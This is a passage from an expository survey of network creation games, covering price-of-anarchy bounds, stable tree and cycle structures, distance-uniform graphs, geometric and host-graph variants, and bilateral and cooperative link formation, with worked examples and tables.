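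Each extra link therefore comes with at least two agents that have a third block link. If these agents were all different, adding up every agent's block links would give at least 2b + 2x, which is more than the exact total of 2b + 2x − 2. Some agents may be counted for two extra links, but Dippel and Vetta show that there are fewer of these overlaps than r has block links. Agent r is too far from any buyer of an extra link to be one of the three, so its block links beyond the first two have not been counted yet. They make up for all but at most one of the overlaps. The total would then be at least 2b + 2x − 1, which still exceeds the exact total, so the block cannot exist.

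### The gap between n and 2n

According to Schlegel, 2n was still the lowest proven threshold in September 2026, and nobody had shown it to be the true one. Below 2(n − 1), the two inequalities for u and v no longer contradict each other, and an agent might pay for two links of a shortest cycle. Dippel and Vetta call this a natural limit of the approach and suggest working out when such a cycle could occur.

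Mamageishvili and colleagues used a computer to study this range. For each cycle length and each way of dividing the payments, they listed simple changes the cycle's agents could make, such as dropping, adding or swapping links along it, and computed the highest α at which none of these changes would help. This value was at most n for cycles of up to seven agents, about 1.03n for eight, 1.08n for nine and 1.2n for ten. Less complete calculations for up to 15 agents peaked at 1.3n, for 13 agents. The researchers conjecture that such simple changes are enough to exclude cycles above 1.3n.

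These figures are upper limits and do not show that cyclic stable networks exist when α is above n. A network that is stable against simple changes may not be stable against more complicated ones. Any counterexample to the revised conjecture must have at least eight agents in its shortest cycle. It must also contain more than one cycle, because Mamageishvili and colleagues prove that no stable network has exactly one when α is at least n.

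Àlvarez and Messegué have already proved a constant bound on the price of anarchy for every α above (1 + ε)n, but the constant is very large. Proving the revised conjecture would mainly lower this bound. If all stable networks were trees for α above n, the price of anarchy would be at most 3.4, and the bound would be close to 7/3 for α just above n.

### Trees have no spare links

A tree has the fewest links that can connect its agents, but losing any link splits it in two. In a star, this cuts off one outer agent, while in the wide trees with a cost near three times the optimum, losing a link at the top cuts off a whole branch.

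Agents in the 2003 game have no reason to guard against this, because their costs depend only on distances in the intact network. Suppose the 1,000 outer agents of a star formed 500 pairs, and one agent in each pair bought a link to the other. An agent that lost its link to the centre could still reach the centre through its partner, so the network would stay connected if any single link failed. But no outer agent buys such a link at a price above 1, and a planner who minimises social cost would not build it at a price above 2.

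In *On Selfish Creation of Robust Networks*, Chauhan, Lenzner and colleagues (2016) try to explain why the internet is surprisingly robust without a central authority. The original game cannot explain this at link prices above 2n, where every stable network is a tree. In their version, agents want a central position and also protection against the random failure of a link. If being cut off has an infinite cost, as in the original game, any chance of a link failing gives every agent in a tree an infinite expected cost, so agents have a reason to pay for second routes. They find that the networks in their model are diverse, and they prove bounds on its price of anarchy.

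## When agents care about their farthest partner

An agent in the original game can accept a few very long routes as long as the sum of its distances stays low. Demaine and colleagues also studied agents that want a guarantee for the worst case. In their max game, agent i has the cost

c_i = α · |s_i| + max_j d(i, j),

so it pays for its links and for the distance to its farthest partner only. Wang (2021), in *On Tree Equilibria in Max-Distance Network Creation Games*, gives two reasons to study such agents. A risk-averse agent plans for the longest route it may need. And when many people pass something on at the same time, as when friends reshare a photo, the largest distance determines how long it takes to reach everyone.

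A link that brought an agent one step closer to everyone else would save it n − 1 in the sum game but only 1 in the max game. A price of α in the max game therefore corresponds to a price of about αn in the sum game, and the unsettled prices around n in the sum game correspond to prices around 1 in the max game.

The star is the social optimum for every α of at least 2/(n − 2), which is about 0.002 for 1,000 agents. It is also stable for these values of α, because linking to all the others would cost an outer agent at least 2 and reduce its distance to the farthest agent by only 1. As in the sum game, the difficulty lies in the other stable networks.

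### Prices at which the ratio is bounded

If an agent drops a link on a cycle of length L, no distance grows by more than L − 2. A stable network therefore has no cycle shorter than α + 2, so it must be a tree when α is at least n. Demaine and colleagues concluded that the price of anarchy is at most 2 for these values of α.

For lower prices they again counted nearby agents, but in the max game an agent usually needs several new links to reduce its largest distance. Suppose every agent has more than Y agents within k steps, and agent u has someone more than 5k steps away. They picked centres as in the sum game, but at distance 3k + 1 from u. Linking to all the centres would reduce u's largest distance by at least k. In a stable network these links must cost at least as much as they save, so there are at least k/α centres, and u has more than Y · k/α agents within 4k + 1 steps. Repeating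 this argument gives a bound of 2^O(√log n), as in the sum game. Mihalák and Schlegel extended a bound of this kind to all link prices and proved that every stable network is a tree when α is above 129.

Wang lowered this threshold to 19 by counting the links inside blocks, the parts of a network that contain its cycles. When α is above 5, a block never has more than three agents in a row with only two links each inside the block, and its agents average at least 2.2 links inside it. But the agents that buy links outside a tree of shortest paths must be far apart, which keeps this average below 2 + 2/⌈(α − 1)/2⌉. When α is above 19, this upper bound is at most 2.2, so no block can exist.

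Wang also showed that a stable tree costs less than three times the optimum. An agent at the end of a longest path could link to the middle of the tree. Because the tree is stable, that link would reduce the agent's greatest distance by at most α. The diameter is therefore at most 2α + 3, and the ratio of the tree's cost to the optimum is less than 1 + (2α + 2)/(α + 2).

| Link price α in the max game | Price of anarchy | Source |
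|---|---|---|
| at most n^(−ε), for a fixed ε > 0 | below 2 + (5/3)(4^⌈1/ε⌉ − 1) | Schlegel |
| between n^(−ε) and 19 | at most 2^O(√log n) | Mihalák and Schlegel |
| above 19 | below 3 | Wang |

At α = 1/√n, for example, the first row gives a limit of 27. Only the middle row allows the ratio to grow without limit. Demaine and colleagues had written that a constant bound for all prices "does not seem impossible".

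### Agents that can only swap links

*Basic Network Creation Games* (Alon, Demaine and colleagues, 2010) removes the link price α. In its game, an agent can only swap one of its links for another, and it does this if the swap lowers its distance cost. It therefore never has to weigh links against distance. Agents can also check quickly whether they are in equilibrium, because each has few swaps to try.

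Alon and colleagues hoped that bounds on the diameter in the swap-only game would also hold for Nash equilibria at every link price. Lavrov, Loh and Messegué (2017), in *Distance-Uniform Graphs with Large Diameter*, warn that applying the bounds this way takes care, because either end of a link may swap it in that game, but only the agent that pays for it can in a Nash equilibrium.

A path a–b–c–d shows the difference. Suppose b pays for its links to a and c, and c pays for its link to d. This path is stable in the sum game for every α of 2 or more, but in the swap-only game, a could replace its link to b with a link to c and reduce its total distance from 6 to 5. Alon and colleagues prove that stars are the only equilibrium trees in the sum version of their game. They write that the result carries over to Nash equilibria, but the path is a counterexample.

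For general networks in the sum version, they proved that the diameter is at most 2^O(√log n), but the largest diameter they could construct was 3, in a network of 13 agents. In *The Diameter of Sum Basic Equilibria Games* (2023), Abiad, Alvarez and Messegué later showed that the diameter is at most 2 in several further classes of networks, including all those without odd cycles.

The max version allows much longer distances. Alon and colleagues place 2k² agents on a grid whose opposite sides join up, and link each agent to its four diagonal neighbours. Everyone's farthest partner is exactly k steps away, so the diameter grows like the square root of the number of agents. A new link does not help, because it shortens routes in one direction but leaves another agent k steps away in a different direction.

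This network is not a Nash equilibrium of the max game at low link prices, because an agent can buy several links at once. With k = 100, there are 20,000 agents. An agent that bought links to three well-spread agents would have everyone within 51 steps instead of 100. At α = 1, it would pay 3 for the links and save 49 in distance. In an expensive Nash equilibrium at this price, no agent can gain by buying links to several parts of the network at once.

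### Networks in which almost everyone is equally far away

Alon and colleagues call a network of n agents ε-distance-uniform if every agent has at least (1 − ε)n agents exactly d steps away, where the distance d, called the critical distance, is the same for all agents. They showed that any large-diameter equilibrium of the sum version can be turned into such a network by linking all agents within a certain number of steps of each other. This reduces the diameter by only slightly more than a factor of log n.

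Àlvarez and Messegué (2020), in *New Insights into the Structure of Equilibria for the Network Creation Game*, found a similar pattern in the Nash equilibria of the sum game. Take two agents v and w. If a third agent is i steps closer to w than to v, a link to w would bring v closer to it by i − 1 steps. The same holds with v and w reversed. In a stable network, neither agent can reduce its total distance to the others by more than α by linking to the other. Their distances to a third agent therefore differ by at most 1 + 2α/n on average, or 3 steps at α = n. If typical distances were in the hundreds, all agents would be at nearly the same distance from most others.

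Random networks also have this property. If a million agents have about 200 random partners each, an agent can reach roughly 40,000 others within two steps. Three steps reach almost everyone, so about 96% of agents are exactly three steps away. Because the number of agents reached grows by a constant factor with each step, the critical distance is at most on the order of log n.

Alon and colleagues conjectured that every distance-uniform network has diameter O(log n). They proved it for a class of highly symmetric networks. If it were true in general, diameters in the sum version of the swap-only game could not exceed a fixed power of log n.

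### A puzzle with long solutions

Lavrov and colleagues refuted the conjecture with networks based on a generalised Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Each node is a word of k symbols in which no two neighbouring symbols are equal. Two words are linked if one of two moves turns one into the other:

- An adjustment changes the last symbol.
- An involution takes the longest ending in which the last two symbols alternate, and exchanges those two symbols throughout it. It turns 124 into 142, and 141 into 414.

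One can get from 123 to 456 in seven moves, passing through 124, 142, 141, 414, 415 and 451. The first symbol can change only when the whole word alternates between the old first symbol and the new one, so each additional symbol in the word roughly doubles the number of moves needed. Lavrov and colleagues prove that 2^k − 1 moves are always enough, and that two words with no symbol in common need exactly that many.

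With a large enough alphabet, almost any two words of k symbols have no symbol in common, so almost all pairs are exactly 2^k − 1 steps apart. Words of ten symbols from an alphabet of about 10,000 give a network of 10^40 nodes. From every node, at least 99% of the others are exactly 1,023 steps away. The base-2 logarithm of 10^40 is about 133. In larger networks of this kind, the critical distance grows faster than any fixed power of log n.

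The refutation left open whether equilibria can have large diameters, because a distance-uniform network need not be stable. A node in the puzzle network has thousands of links, and for the network to be stable, some agent must be willing to pay for each one.

### From the puzzle to a stable network

OpenAI's GPT Astra model found a proof that solves this problem for the max game, and Schlegel verified and published it in September 2026. The main theorem is that at α = 1, the price of anarchy is 2^Θ(√log n) along an infinite sequence of network sizes n, meaning 2 raised to a power between two fixed positive multiples of √log n. The upper bound was already known, but the lower bound is new and shows that no constant bounds the price of anarchy of the max game.

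The construction has three steps:

1. Take the puzzle network for words of k symbols.
2. Make two copies of every word, labelled 0 and 1. If two words are linked in the puzzle network, link copy 0 of each to copy 1 of the other, and remove the original links. Every step now changes the label. Mathematicians call the result the bipartite double cover.
3. Put a new agent in the middle of every link, so that each link becomes two. The middle agent buys both of them, and the word agents buy nothing.

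The second step makes the distances depend on the labels. Two copies with the same label are always an even number of links apart, so if their words share no symbol, they are 2^k links apart instead of 2^k − 1. The third step doubles these distances and gives every link a buyer whose largest distance would grow if the link were removed.

Let R = 2^(k+1), and let a middle agent's symbols be all the symbols in the two words it stands between. If two agents share no symbol, the distance between them depends only on what kind of agents they are.

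| Two agents that share no symbol | Distance |
|---|---|
| word agents with the same label | R |
| word agents with different labels | R − 2 |
| a word agent and a middle agent | R − 1 |
| two middle agents | R |

For agents that share symbols, these values are upper limits. Every agent's largest distance is therefore exactly R. A word agent's cost is R, and a middle agent's cost is R + 2 because it also pays for two links.

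### Why no agent can gain

An agent can switch to any set of partners, but it cannot gain by buying more than R links, because that would cost at least as much as it pays now. The agent and its up to R new partners have at most 2k symbols each. Together they use at most 2k(R + 1) of the alphabet's 2k(R + 1) + 3 symbols, which leaves at least three unused. Two are enough to write a word that alternates between them. So for any such change, the network contains word agents with either label, and a middle agent, that share no symbol with the agent or its new partners. One of these is always far enough away to make the change unprofitable.

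Suppose a word agent buys t ≥ 1 links. Before the purchase, a word agent with the same label and only unused symbols was R steps away. That agent is at least R − 2 steps from each new partner, so it is still at least R − 1 steps from the buyer. The buyer pays t ≥ 1 and saves at most 1, so the purchase does not benefit it.

A middle agent could buy just one link, to some agent x. Some agent of the same kind as x, with only unused symbols and, if x is a word agent, the same label, is R steps from x. The middle agent's largest distance is then at least R + 1, so its cost is at least 1 + (R + 1), which is its current cost.

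If a middle agent buys two or more links, another middle agent with only unused symbols is at least R − 1 steps from each of the buyer's partners. The buyer's largest distance is therefore still at least R, and its cost is at least R + 2. No change lowers any agent's cost, so the network is stable.

### How expensive the network is

For k = 2, R is 8 and the alphabet has 39 symbols. There are 39 · 38 = 1,482 words, which give 2,964 word agents and 56,316 middle agents, or 59,280 in all. The agents' distance costs add up to 59,280 · 8 = 474,240, and the 112,632 links cost 1 each, for a total cost of 586,872. A star with the same number of agents costs 177,838, so the ratio is about 3.3.

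| Symbols per word | Agents | Largest distance | Cost relative to a star |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59,280 | 8 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 120,382,080 | 16 | 6.0 |
| 4 | about 1.3 trillion | 32 | 11.3 |

Each additional symbol doubles the largest distance and nearly doubles the ratio, but it multiplies the number of agents by thousands. The theorem therefore shows that the ratio grows without bound, but the losses it demonstrates in networks of realistic size are moderate. Other stable networks could be worse, since the exponent is close to √log₂ n in Schlegel's lower bound and about twice that in the best upper bound.

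### A result for one price

These networks are stable only because indifferent agents do not change their links. At α = 1, a word agent can buy a link to any word agent with the other label and reduce its largest distance from R to R − 1, which saves exactly the price of the link. It would buy the link if the price were any lower. If the price were any higher, a middle agent would replace its two links with a single link to a word agent with which it shares no symbol, since this would save α and add only 1 to its largest distance. Schlegel leaves open which other prices allow an unbounded ratio. The known bounds rule out any fixed price above 19.

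The construction does not settle the corresponding conjecture for the sum game either, because these networks are not stable there. In the network of 59,280 agents, a typical middle agent that dropped one of its links would save 1 in the max game, but its largest distance would rise from 8 to 11. Only 36 agents would be 11 steps away, though, and most of the others would be no farther than before. The agent's average distance would rise by less than one step, so in the sum game at the corresponding price, α = n, it would save more on the link than it lost in distance.

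## Links of different lengths and restricted sets of links

The 2003 game suits a network of business contacts better than a network of cables or roads, where a link of 100 kilometres costs more to build than a link of one kilometre and takes longer to cross. In the host-graph model of Bilò and colleagues, which takes account of such lengths, agent u has the cost

α · (total length of the links u buys) + Σ_v d(u, v).

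where d(u, v) is now the length of the shortest route. They call this the Generalized Network Creation Game, and the 2003 game is the case in which all lengths are one. The unit of length does not matter, because switching from kilometres to miles multiplies every cost by the same factor. The parameter α is now a price per unit of length.

### How long a detour agents accept

Suppose u and v could have a direct link of length w, but the shortest route between them in the network is longer than (α + 1)w. If u buys the link, it pays αw and shortens its distance to v by more than αw, so the link is worth buying. In a stable network, therefore, the shortest route between two agents is at most α + 1 times as long as a direct link they could have. If the shortest route in the host graph passes through other agents, this limit applies to each link on that route, and so to the whole route. A planner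 counts the saving at both ends, so in the social optimum the limit is α/2 + 1.

This stretch property gives a weak bound when all links have length one. At α = 50 it allows distances of 51 steps, while the single-path argument, which is based also on the distances to agents along the route, allows only 14. When lengths vary, a long route may consist of two long links with a single agent in between, so a new link may shorten only one distance.

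### A bound that grows with the link price

In many applications the lengths obey the triangle inequality, which means a direct link is never longer than a route through other agents. Straight-line distances have this property. Bilò and colleagues prove that when the inequality holds, the price of anarchy is at most (α + 2)/2 for any number of agents.

The bound comes from comparing a stable network with the optimum one pair of agents at a time. A pair contributes twice its distance to the social cost, plus αw if a link of length w joins the two agents. If the stable network links them, they contribute (α + 2)w. In the optimum, they are at least w apart and contribute at least 2w, so the ratio is at most (α + 2)/2. If only the optimum links them, the stretch property limits the ratio to 2(α + 1)/(α + 2), which is never higher than (α + 2)/2.

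If neither network links them, their shortest route in the optimum passes through some agent z. In the stable network, u does not gain by buying a link to z, so

(α + 2) · w(u, z) + d(z, v) ≥ d(u, z) + d(u, v).

The same holds with u and v exchanged. When we add the two inequalities, the distances to z cancel, leaving

2d(u, v) ≤ (α + 2) · (w(u, z) + w(z, v)).

The last bracket is at most the distance between u and v in the optimum, so the ratio is again at most (α + 2)/2.

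A star with the wrong centre can come arbitrarily close to this bound. For example, let α be 10 and let a village have 100 houses, each 0.2 from a well and 0.4 from one another. A remote farm is 1 from the well and 1.2 from each house. The well, the farm and the houses are the 102 agents. In the optimum, every other agent has a link to the well, and the links have a total length of 21. If the farm has instead bought a link to every other agent, the total length is 121. In either star, each link adds 212 times its length to the social cost, 10 for its price and 202 for the routes that use it. The social cost is therefore 4,452 with the well at the centre and 25,652 with the farm at the centre, a ratio of about 5.8. With more houses, the ratio approaches 6, which is (α + 2)/2.

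No agent gains by deviating from the expensive star. A house that buys a link to the well pays 2, and its distance to the well falls from 2.2 to 0.2, which saves 2. The link does not bring it closer to the other houses, because they still have no links to the well. A link to another house costs 4 and also saves 2. If all the houses bought links to the well together, each would pay 2 and save 200.

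This network does not depend on a tie, unlike the expensive networks at whole-number prices in the 2003 game, which stop being equilibria after the slightest change in price. If the houses are 0.21 from the well instead of 0.2, a link to the well costs 2.1 and still saves 2. The ratio falls only to about 5.5.

The distances in this example are measured along a tree, the star around the well. Bilò and colleagues show that whenever a tree defines the lengths in this way, every stable network is a tree, and the defining tree is both stable and optimal. The price of stability is therefore 1. If a designer proposed the links to the well, no one would gain by deviating. Without a proposal, the village may end up with a network that costs almost six times as much.

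### How much lengths have to differ

In the village, the longest link is six times as long as the shortest. If lengths can only be 1 or 2, the price of anarchy for α above 1 is at most of the order of √α, the same as the oldest bound for the 2003 game. Bilò and colleagues expect the sharper methods for that game to carry over too. For α up to 1, they find that the price of anarchy is exactly 1 when α is below 1/2, 3/(α + 2) from there to just below 1, and 3/2 at α = 1. It jumps from almost 1 to 3/2 because agents buy every link of length 1 when α is below 1 but may leave some out when α reaches 1.

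Links between points on a map can easily differ greatly in length. *Efficiency and Stability in Euclidean Network Design* (Friedemann, Lenzner and colleagues, 2021) sharpens the analysis of an example in which all agents are on a straight line. For α = 1,000, one agent is at position 0 and 100 others are at positions from 1 to about 1.22, each 0.2% farther out than the one before. The agent at 0 pays for a link to each of the others, forming a star. A direct link between two neighbours among the 100 would avoid the detour through position 0, but even the cheapest such link costs 2 and saves 2, so neither gains by adding it. The star costs about 132,700 in total, while a path along the line costs about 2,180, so the ratio is 61. As α increases, examples of this kind give a ratio of about 0.6 · α^(2/3).

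### Arbitrary lengths

Link prices need not increase with geographic distance. For example, a cable across a mountain may cost more than a longer one around it. If a link's length in the model is proportional to its price, a direct link can be longer than a detour, and an agent may still have to buy it.

Suppose there are three agents a, b and c, and α = 10. The link between a and b has length 0, the one between b and c length 1, and the one between a and c length 6. The optimum uses the first two links and costs 14. The network with the first and third links is also stable if a pays 60 for the link to c. Agent a cannot buy the link between b and c, and it would lose contact with c by dropping its own. Agent b would pay 10 for the link to c and reduce its distance by only 5. Agent c would pay 10 for the same link and save 5 on each of its two distances, so it would gain nothing. This network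 costs 84, six times the optimum.

The ratio in this example is again (α + 2)/2, and Bilò and colleagues conjecture that it is never higher for any choice of link lengths. They could prove only an upper bound of ((α + 2)/2)², which Friedemann and colleagues lowered to 2(α + 1) for α above about 4.8. At α = 10, the conjectured bound is 6, the first proven bound is 36, and the improved one is 22.

| Lengths in the host graph | Price of anarchy | Source |
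|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2, with α above 1 | at most of the order of √α | Bilò and colleagues |
| points on a line or in a plane | at least about 0.6 · α^(2/3) for high α, at most (α + 2)/2 | Friedemann and colleagues; Bilò and colleagues |
| distances along a tree | (α + 2)/2 | Bilò and colleagues |
| any that obey the triangle inequality | (α + 2)/2 | Bilò and colleagues |
| arbitrary | at least (α + 2)/2, at most 2(α + 1) | Bilò and colleagues; Friedemann and colleagues |

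### When some links are not on offer

Giving a link infinite length rules it out. In *The Price of Anarchy in Cooperative Network Creation Games*, Demaine, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2009) study host graphs in which every available link has length one and all others are forbidden. A star may no longer be possible, so the optimum depends on the host graph.

When the buyer pays the full price α of a link, the price of anarchy is at most of order √α for α below n. For α above n, it is at most n²/α and at most of order √n. On some host graphs it reaches the order of α/n or n²/α, whichever is smaller. The upper and lower bounds meet at α = n^(3/2), where both are of order √n. In the unrestricted game, every stable network at this value of α is a tree if n is above 4, and costs at most 3.4 times the optimum.

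The bad host graphs are rings of hubs. Between each hub and the next, the host graph offers a long path of k links and a short path of two links through a middle agent. In the stable network, the long paths connect the hubs, and each middle agent has a long path of its own to one of its two hubs. A hub can buy only one link of the short path, which alone does not bring it any closer to the next hub. The middle agent can buy both links, but this brings it at most 2k steps closer to each of the other agents, for a total gain of less than 2kn. If α is 2kn or more, it does not buy them, even though they would give the whole ring a shortcut. Demaine and colleagues give this construction for a game in which agents can split the price of a link, and report that a similar one works when the buyer pays alone.

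Forbidding links restricts the planner as well as the agents, so the ratio can rise or fall. It can fall if the worst stable network needs one of the forbidden links. But if the host graph still contains every link that the optimum and the worst stable network use, the ratio can only rise or stay the same. The optimum costs the same as before, and the worst network is still stable because its agents have fewer alternatives. Other networks may also become stable if the moves that used to break them up are no longer possible. The upper bounds for the 2003 game all depend on such moves, in which an agent links directly to someone far away.

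### Street grids and free links in the max game

In *The Max-Distance Network Creation Game on General Host Graphs*, Bilò, Gualà and colleagues (2014) find similar losses when each agent cares only about its distance to the farthest other agent. One of their host graphs is a square grid.

In the stable network on a grid of 102 by 102 agents with α = 100, every column is fully linked from top to bottom, but only one link joins each column to the next, alternately in row 1 and row 51. Routes across the grid therefore wind up and down the columns, and even the most central agents are about 2,600 steps from the agent farthest from them. The network is stable because agents can link only to their neighbours on the grid, and a new link to the next column skips at most 100 steps, which is no more than its price. In the unrestricted game, an outlying agent could cut its largest distance by far more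 than 100 with one link to a well-chosen agent. An agent's largest distance averages about 3,900 steps in the stable network, compared with about 150 in a tree of shortest paths from the middle of the grid. Links add about 100 per agent in both networks, so the stable network costs about 16 times as much as the tree.

On square grids, the price of anarchy is at least of the order of α or n/α, whichever is smaller. For α above √n, no host graph gives a higher order. When α is at least n, the price of anarchy is at most 2 on every host graph, as in the unrestricted max game. If the host graph has n − 1 + h links, the price of anarchy is at most proportional to h + 1, so it stays low when there are few links to choose from.

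Bilò and colleagues also construct host graphs on which the ratio is of the order of √n even when links are free. They place junctions on a grid whose opposite sides join up, similar to the one described for the swap-only game, and connect neighbouring junctions by short paths. The host graph also lets each junction link to every other junction in its row or column. With 20,000 junctions and 40,000 agents on the paths between them, each junction is 200 steps from the farthest junction. As in the swap-only game, a new link helps in only one direction, so the junction halfway around the grid in both directions stays 200 steps away. An agent at a junction could therefore add all 198 of its free links without reducing its largest distance. If every junction added its links, no two agents would be more than 8 steps apart.

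A restricted host graph can help agents find a best response quickly. On a street grid, an agent has at most four possible links and so at most 16 sets of links to compare. Bilò and colleagues point out that the restriction makes good decisions easy but also allows very costly stable networks.

### Finding a stable network

In the 2003 game, we know a stable network and the optimum for every price α, but we know neither in general once link lengths vary. In *Geometric Network Creation Games*, Bilò and colleagues prove that stable networks exist when lengths are distances along a tree, and when every length is 1 or 2, provided α is at most 1 or at least 3. They leave open whether a stable network always exists when lengths obey the triangle inequality. Existence is also open on host graphs with forbidden links, in both the sum game and the max game. In the max game, however, a tree of shortest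 paths from a central agent is stable if α is at least the distance from that agent to the farthest agent in the host graph.

Friedemann and colleagues show with an example at α = 1 that improving moves can cycle here too, even if all agents are points in a plane. Finding a best response is NP-hard for points in a plane and for distances along a tree. With lengths of 1 and 2, even checking whether a given network is stable is NP-hard. The proof builds a network in which only one agent might be able to improve, and that agent can do so only if a certain graph has a smaller vertex cover, a set of nodes that includes at least one end of every link. Friedemann and colleagues add that finding the optimum is NP-hard when lengths obey the triangle inequality, and they conjecture the same for points in space.

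The optimum can also be very unstable. Suppose three towns with 101 agents each are at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 1, and links within a town cost almost nothing. At α = 10,000, the optimum has a link along each side. An agent that pays for one of these links has a cost of about 10,202. If it drops the link, its messages to one town have to go through the other, but its cost falls to about 303, so its cost in the optimum is about 34 times as high as it would be without the link.

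### Networks that are nearly stable and nearly optimal

Friedemann and colleagues therefore relax both goals. In a (β, γ)-network, no agent can reduce its cost by more than a factor β, and the social cost is at most γ times the optimum. An exact Nash equilibrium has β = 1, and a socially optimal network has γ = 1.

In the complete network, no change can shorten an agent's distances, so its distance cost is already as low as possible. Its links cost at most α times that amount, because their total length is at most the sum of its distances. The agent can therefore reduce its total cost by at most a factor of α + 1. The network costs at most α/2 + 1 times the optimum. The argument extends to arbitrary lengths if one omits every link longer than a detour, so a network with β = α + 1 always exists.

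At α = 10, an agent in such a network might still be able to cut its cost by a factor of 11. For points in a plane or in a space of fixed dimension, a simple algorithm does much better when links are cheap or agents are numerous. It uses spanners, which are sparse networks whose routes are at most a fixed factor longer than the straight-line distance. In known constructions, each agent pays for only a few links.

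The algorithm first checks whether most agents are crowded into one small area. If not, it builds a spanner on all the points. In that case, every agent is far from many others, so its distance cost is high whatever it does, and its few links add relatively little. If there is a crowd, the algorithm builds the spanner only for the crowd and its surroundings, where links are short. Each remaining agent buys a single link to the nearest agent in that area. It needs a link to stay connected, and no other link would be much better because most agents are close together.

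When α is at most the cube root of n, this gives a network in which β and γ are both below a constant. The guarantee weakens for higher prices. If one switches to the shortest possible tree when α is above n^(3/2), the guarantee is at worst of the order of α^(2/3). The number of steps grows only as n².

The bad examples above need special layouts, such as the lone agent beside a dense crowd. Regular and random layouts are much easier. On a rectangular grid of points in the plane, the links between neighbours form a (4, 4)-network. If n agents are scattered at random over a square and α grows more slowly than n, then for any ε > 0 there is almost certainly a (1 + ε, 1 + ε)-network once n is large. So if agents ignored gains of 1%, a designer could propose a network within 1% of the optimum and they would accept it. Without a designer, they might still settle on a worse network, because the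 result for random points does not rule out costly equilibria.

### Networks for local routing

All these games assume that messages take the shortest route, which requires someone to know that route. Lenzner and Machaira (2026), in *Greedy Routing Reachability Games*, study networks in which each agent knows only positions and its own partners. In greedy routing, an agent passes a message to a partner that is closer to the destination than itself, and the routing fails if the message reaches an agent with no such partner. One application is sensors dropped over an area where an earthquake has destroyed the communication network.

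An agent in this game pays only for the number of links it buys, regardless of the lengths of links and routes, and its cost is infinite if it cannot reach everyone by greedy routing. If links work in one direction only, stable networks exist and always have the lowest possible total cost. For every destination, an agent then needs its own link to someone closer to that destination, and no one else can buy that link for it. Nobody can free-ride, so when each agent minimises its own cost, the total is minimised too.

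If links work in both directions, a link that one agent buys can also serve the agent at the other end, and some inefficiency returns. Lenzner and Machaira prove that the price of anarchy is between 1.75 and 1.8 for points in a plane and less than 2 in higher dimensions. Best responses can still cycle, but an efficient algorithm finds an almost stable network with at most 80% more links than the sparsest one that supports greedy routing. The Delaunay triangulation, a standard way to join points into triangles, also supports greedy routing but guarantees only a factor of 3.

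## Links that need consent or shared payment

In the network creation games so far, an agent that wants a link simply buys it, and the agent at the other end has no say. A friendship or a contract between two internet providers needs the agreement of both sides, and both have to put something into it. Corbo and Parkes therefore introduced the bilateral game in 2005, in which both ends must ask for a link and pay α each. (Some papers let the two ends split α instead, which only rescales the price.)

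An agent acting alone can only drop links here, so the Nash equilibrium rules out very little. The empty network is an equilibrium, and so is a path of 1,000 agents, whatever the price of a link. *The Impact of Cooperation in Bilateral Network Creation* (Friedrich, Lenzner and colleagues, 2022) shows that the Nash equilibria are exactly the networks in which no agent gains by dropping a single link.

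Corbo and Parkes instead used Jackson and Wolinsky's pairwise stability, in which no agent gains by dropping a link and no two agents would agree to add one.

When links are cheap, this rule leads to better networks than buying alone. At a total price of 1.5, two outer agents of a star would each pay 0.75 for a link between them and save 1 in distance, so they build it. In the 2003 game, neither would pay the full 1.5 to save 1. For α up to 1, every pairwise stable network is a social optimum. Above 1, the star is the only optimum, but much more expensive networks are also stable.

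### Why central agents refuse

Suppose 1,000 chains of ten agents branch out from one central agent, so that n = 10,001, and let α = 250. Nobody drops a link, because that would disconnect the network. A link to the centre would bring the agent at the outer end of a chain nine steps closer to almost everyone and reduce its total distance by 89,935. The same link would bring the centre closer only to agents in that chain and reduce its total distance by 25. The centre would have to pay 250 for the link, so it refuses.

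Two agents at the outer ends of different chains would save 100 each by linking, which is also too little. No new link would save the agent nearer the centre more than 100. The network is therefore pairwise stable, and it costs about 5.4 times as much as a star. In the 2003 game, the outer agent would buy the link to the centre, because it would not need the centre's consent.

Demaine and colleagues prove that chains of length d are stable whenever α is above 2d², so their length can grow like √α. When α is below n, distances make up most of a star's cost, and the ratio of the chain network's cost to the star's is of the order of √α. When α is above n, links make up most of the star's cost. Links cost the same in both networks, so the ratio falls to the order of n/√α. Corbo and Parkes had already proved that the ratio is never of a higher order for any stable network, so the price of anarchy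 is of the order of √α or n/√α, whichever is smaller. It is highest at α = n, where it is of the order of √n.

In the max game, three equal chains joined at a centre are enough to form a stable but costly network. If two agents on different chains consider a link, the one nearer the centre refuses at any price, because the link would not bring it closer to the far end of the third chain. With three chains of 333 agents and α = 1, the network costs about 126 times as much as a star. Demaine and colleagues show that the price of anarchy is of the order of n/(α + 1) for α up to n, and at most 2 above that.

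Requiring consent also keeps cycles stable at high link prices. In the 2003 game, every stable network of 100 agents is a tree once α is above 200. In the bilateral game, a ring of 100 agents is pairwise stable at α = 2,000. An agent that dropped a link would save 2,000 but add 2,450 to its distance cost, and a new link would cost each of its two agents 2,000 and save each at most 1,201. In the 2003 game, an agent could move its link one place along the ring without the new partner's consent. In the bilateral game, the new partner would have to pay 2,000 for a third link and would gain very little.

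Corbo and Parkes conjectured that every stable network of the 2003 game is also pairwise stable in their own game. Friedrich and colleagues found a counterexample, in which an agent uses a link it would drop if it had to pay for it.

### Letting anyone contribute

In the network of chains, the outer agent could pay the centre's share of the link and still be far better off, but the bilateral game does not allow such payments. In the cooperative game, which Albers and co-authors had studied earlier, any agent may offer money towards any link, including a link between two others. The link exists once the offers add up to α.

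In their 2009 paper, Demaine and colleagues call a network a collaborative equilibrium if no group of agents can gain by changing what its members pay towards a single link. Apart from ties, this means that every existing link is worth at least α to all agents together, and every missing link at most α. Adding or removing a single link would therefore not lower the social cost.

Joint payment removes the externality for one link at a time. In the cycle of five agents, each link is worth 10 to the group but only 4 to its buyer, who drops it at α = 8. In the cooperative game, the two ends could pay 3.2 each and their two neighbours 0.8 each, and all four would be better off than without the link. With joint payment, the complete network is an equilibrium up to α = 2 and the star is an equilibrium from α = 2 upwards. This eliminates the range between 1 and 2 in which self-interested buyers leave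 out worthwhile links.

Demaine and colleagues let agents bid on one link after another. This process also settles, because each change lowers the social cost and so no network can recur, whereas moves in the 2003 game can lead back to an earlier network. The final network can still have a higher social cost than necessary, because an improvement may require several links to change at once. At α = 8, for example, the cycle of five agents costs 70 and a star costs 64. The bidding also relies on agents revealing what a link is worth to them, and an agent that expects others to cover the price has a reason to understate that value.

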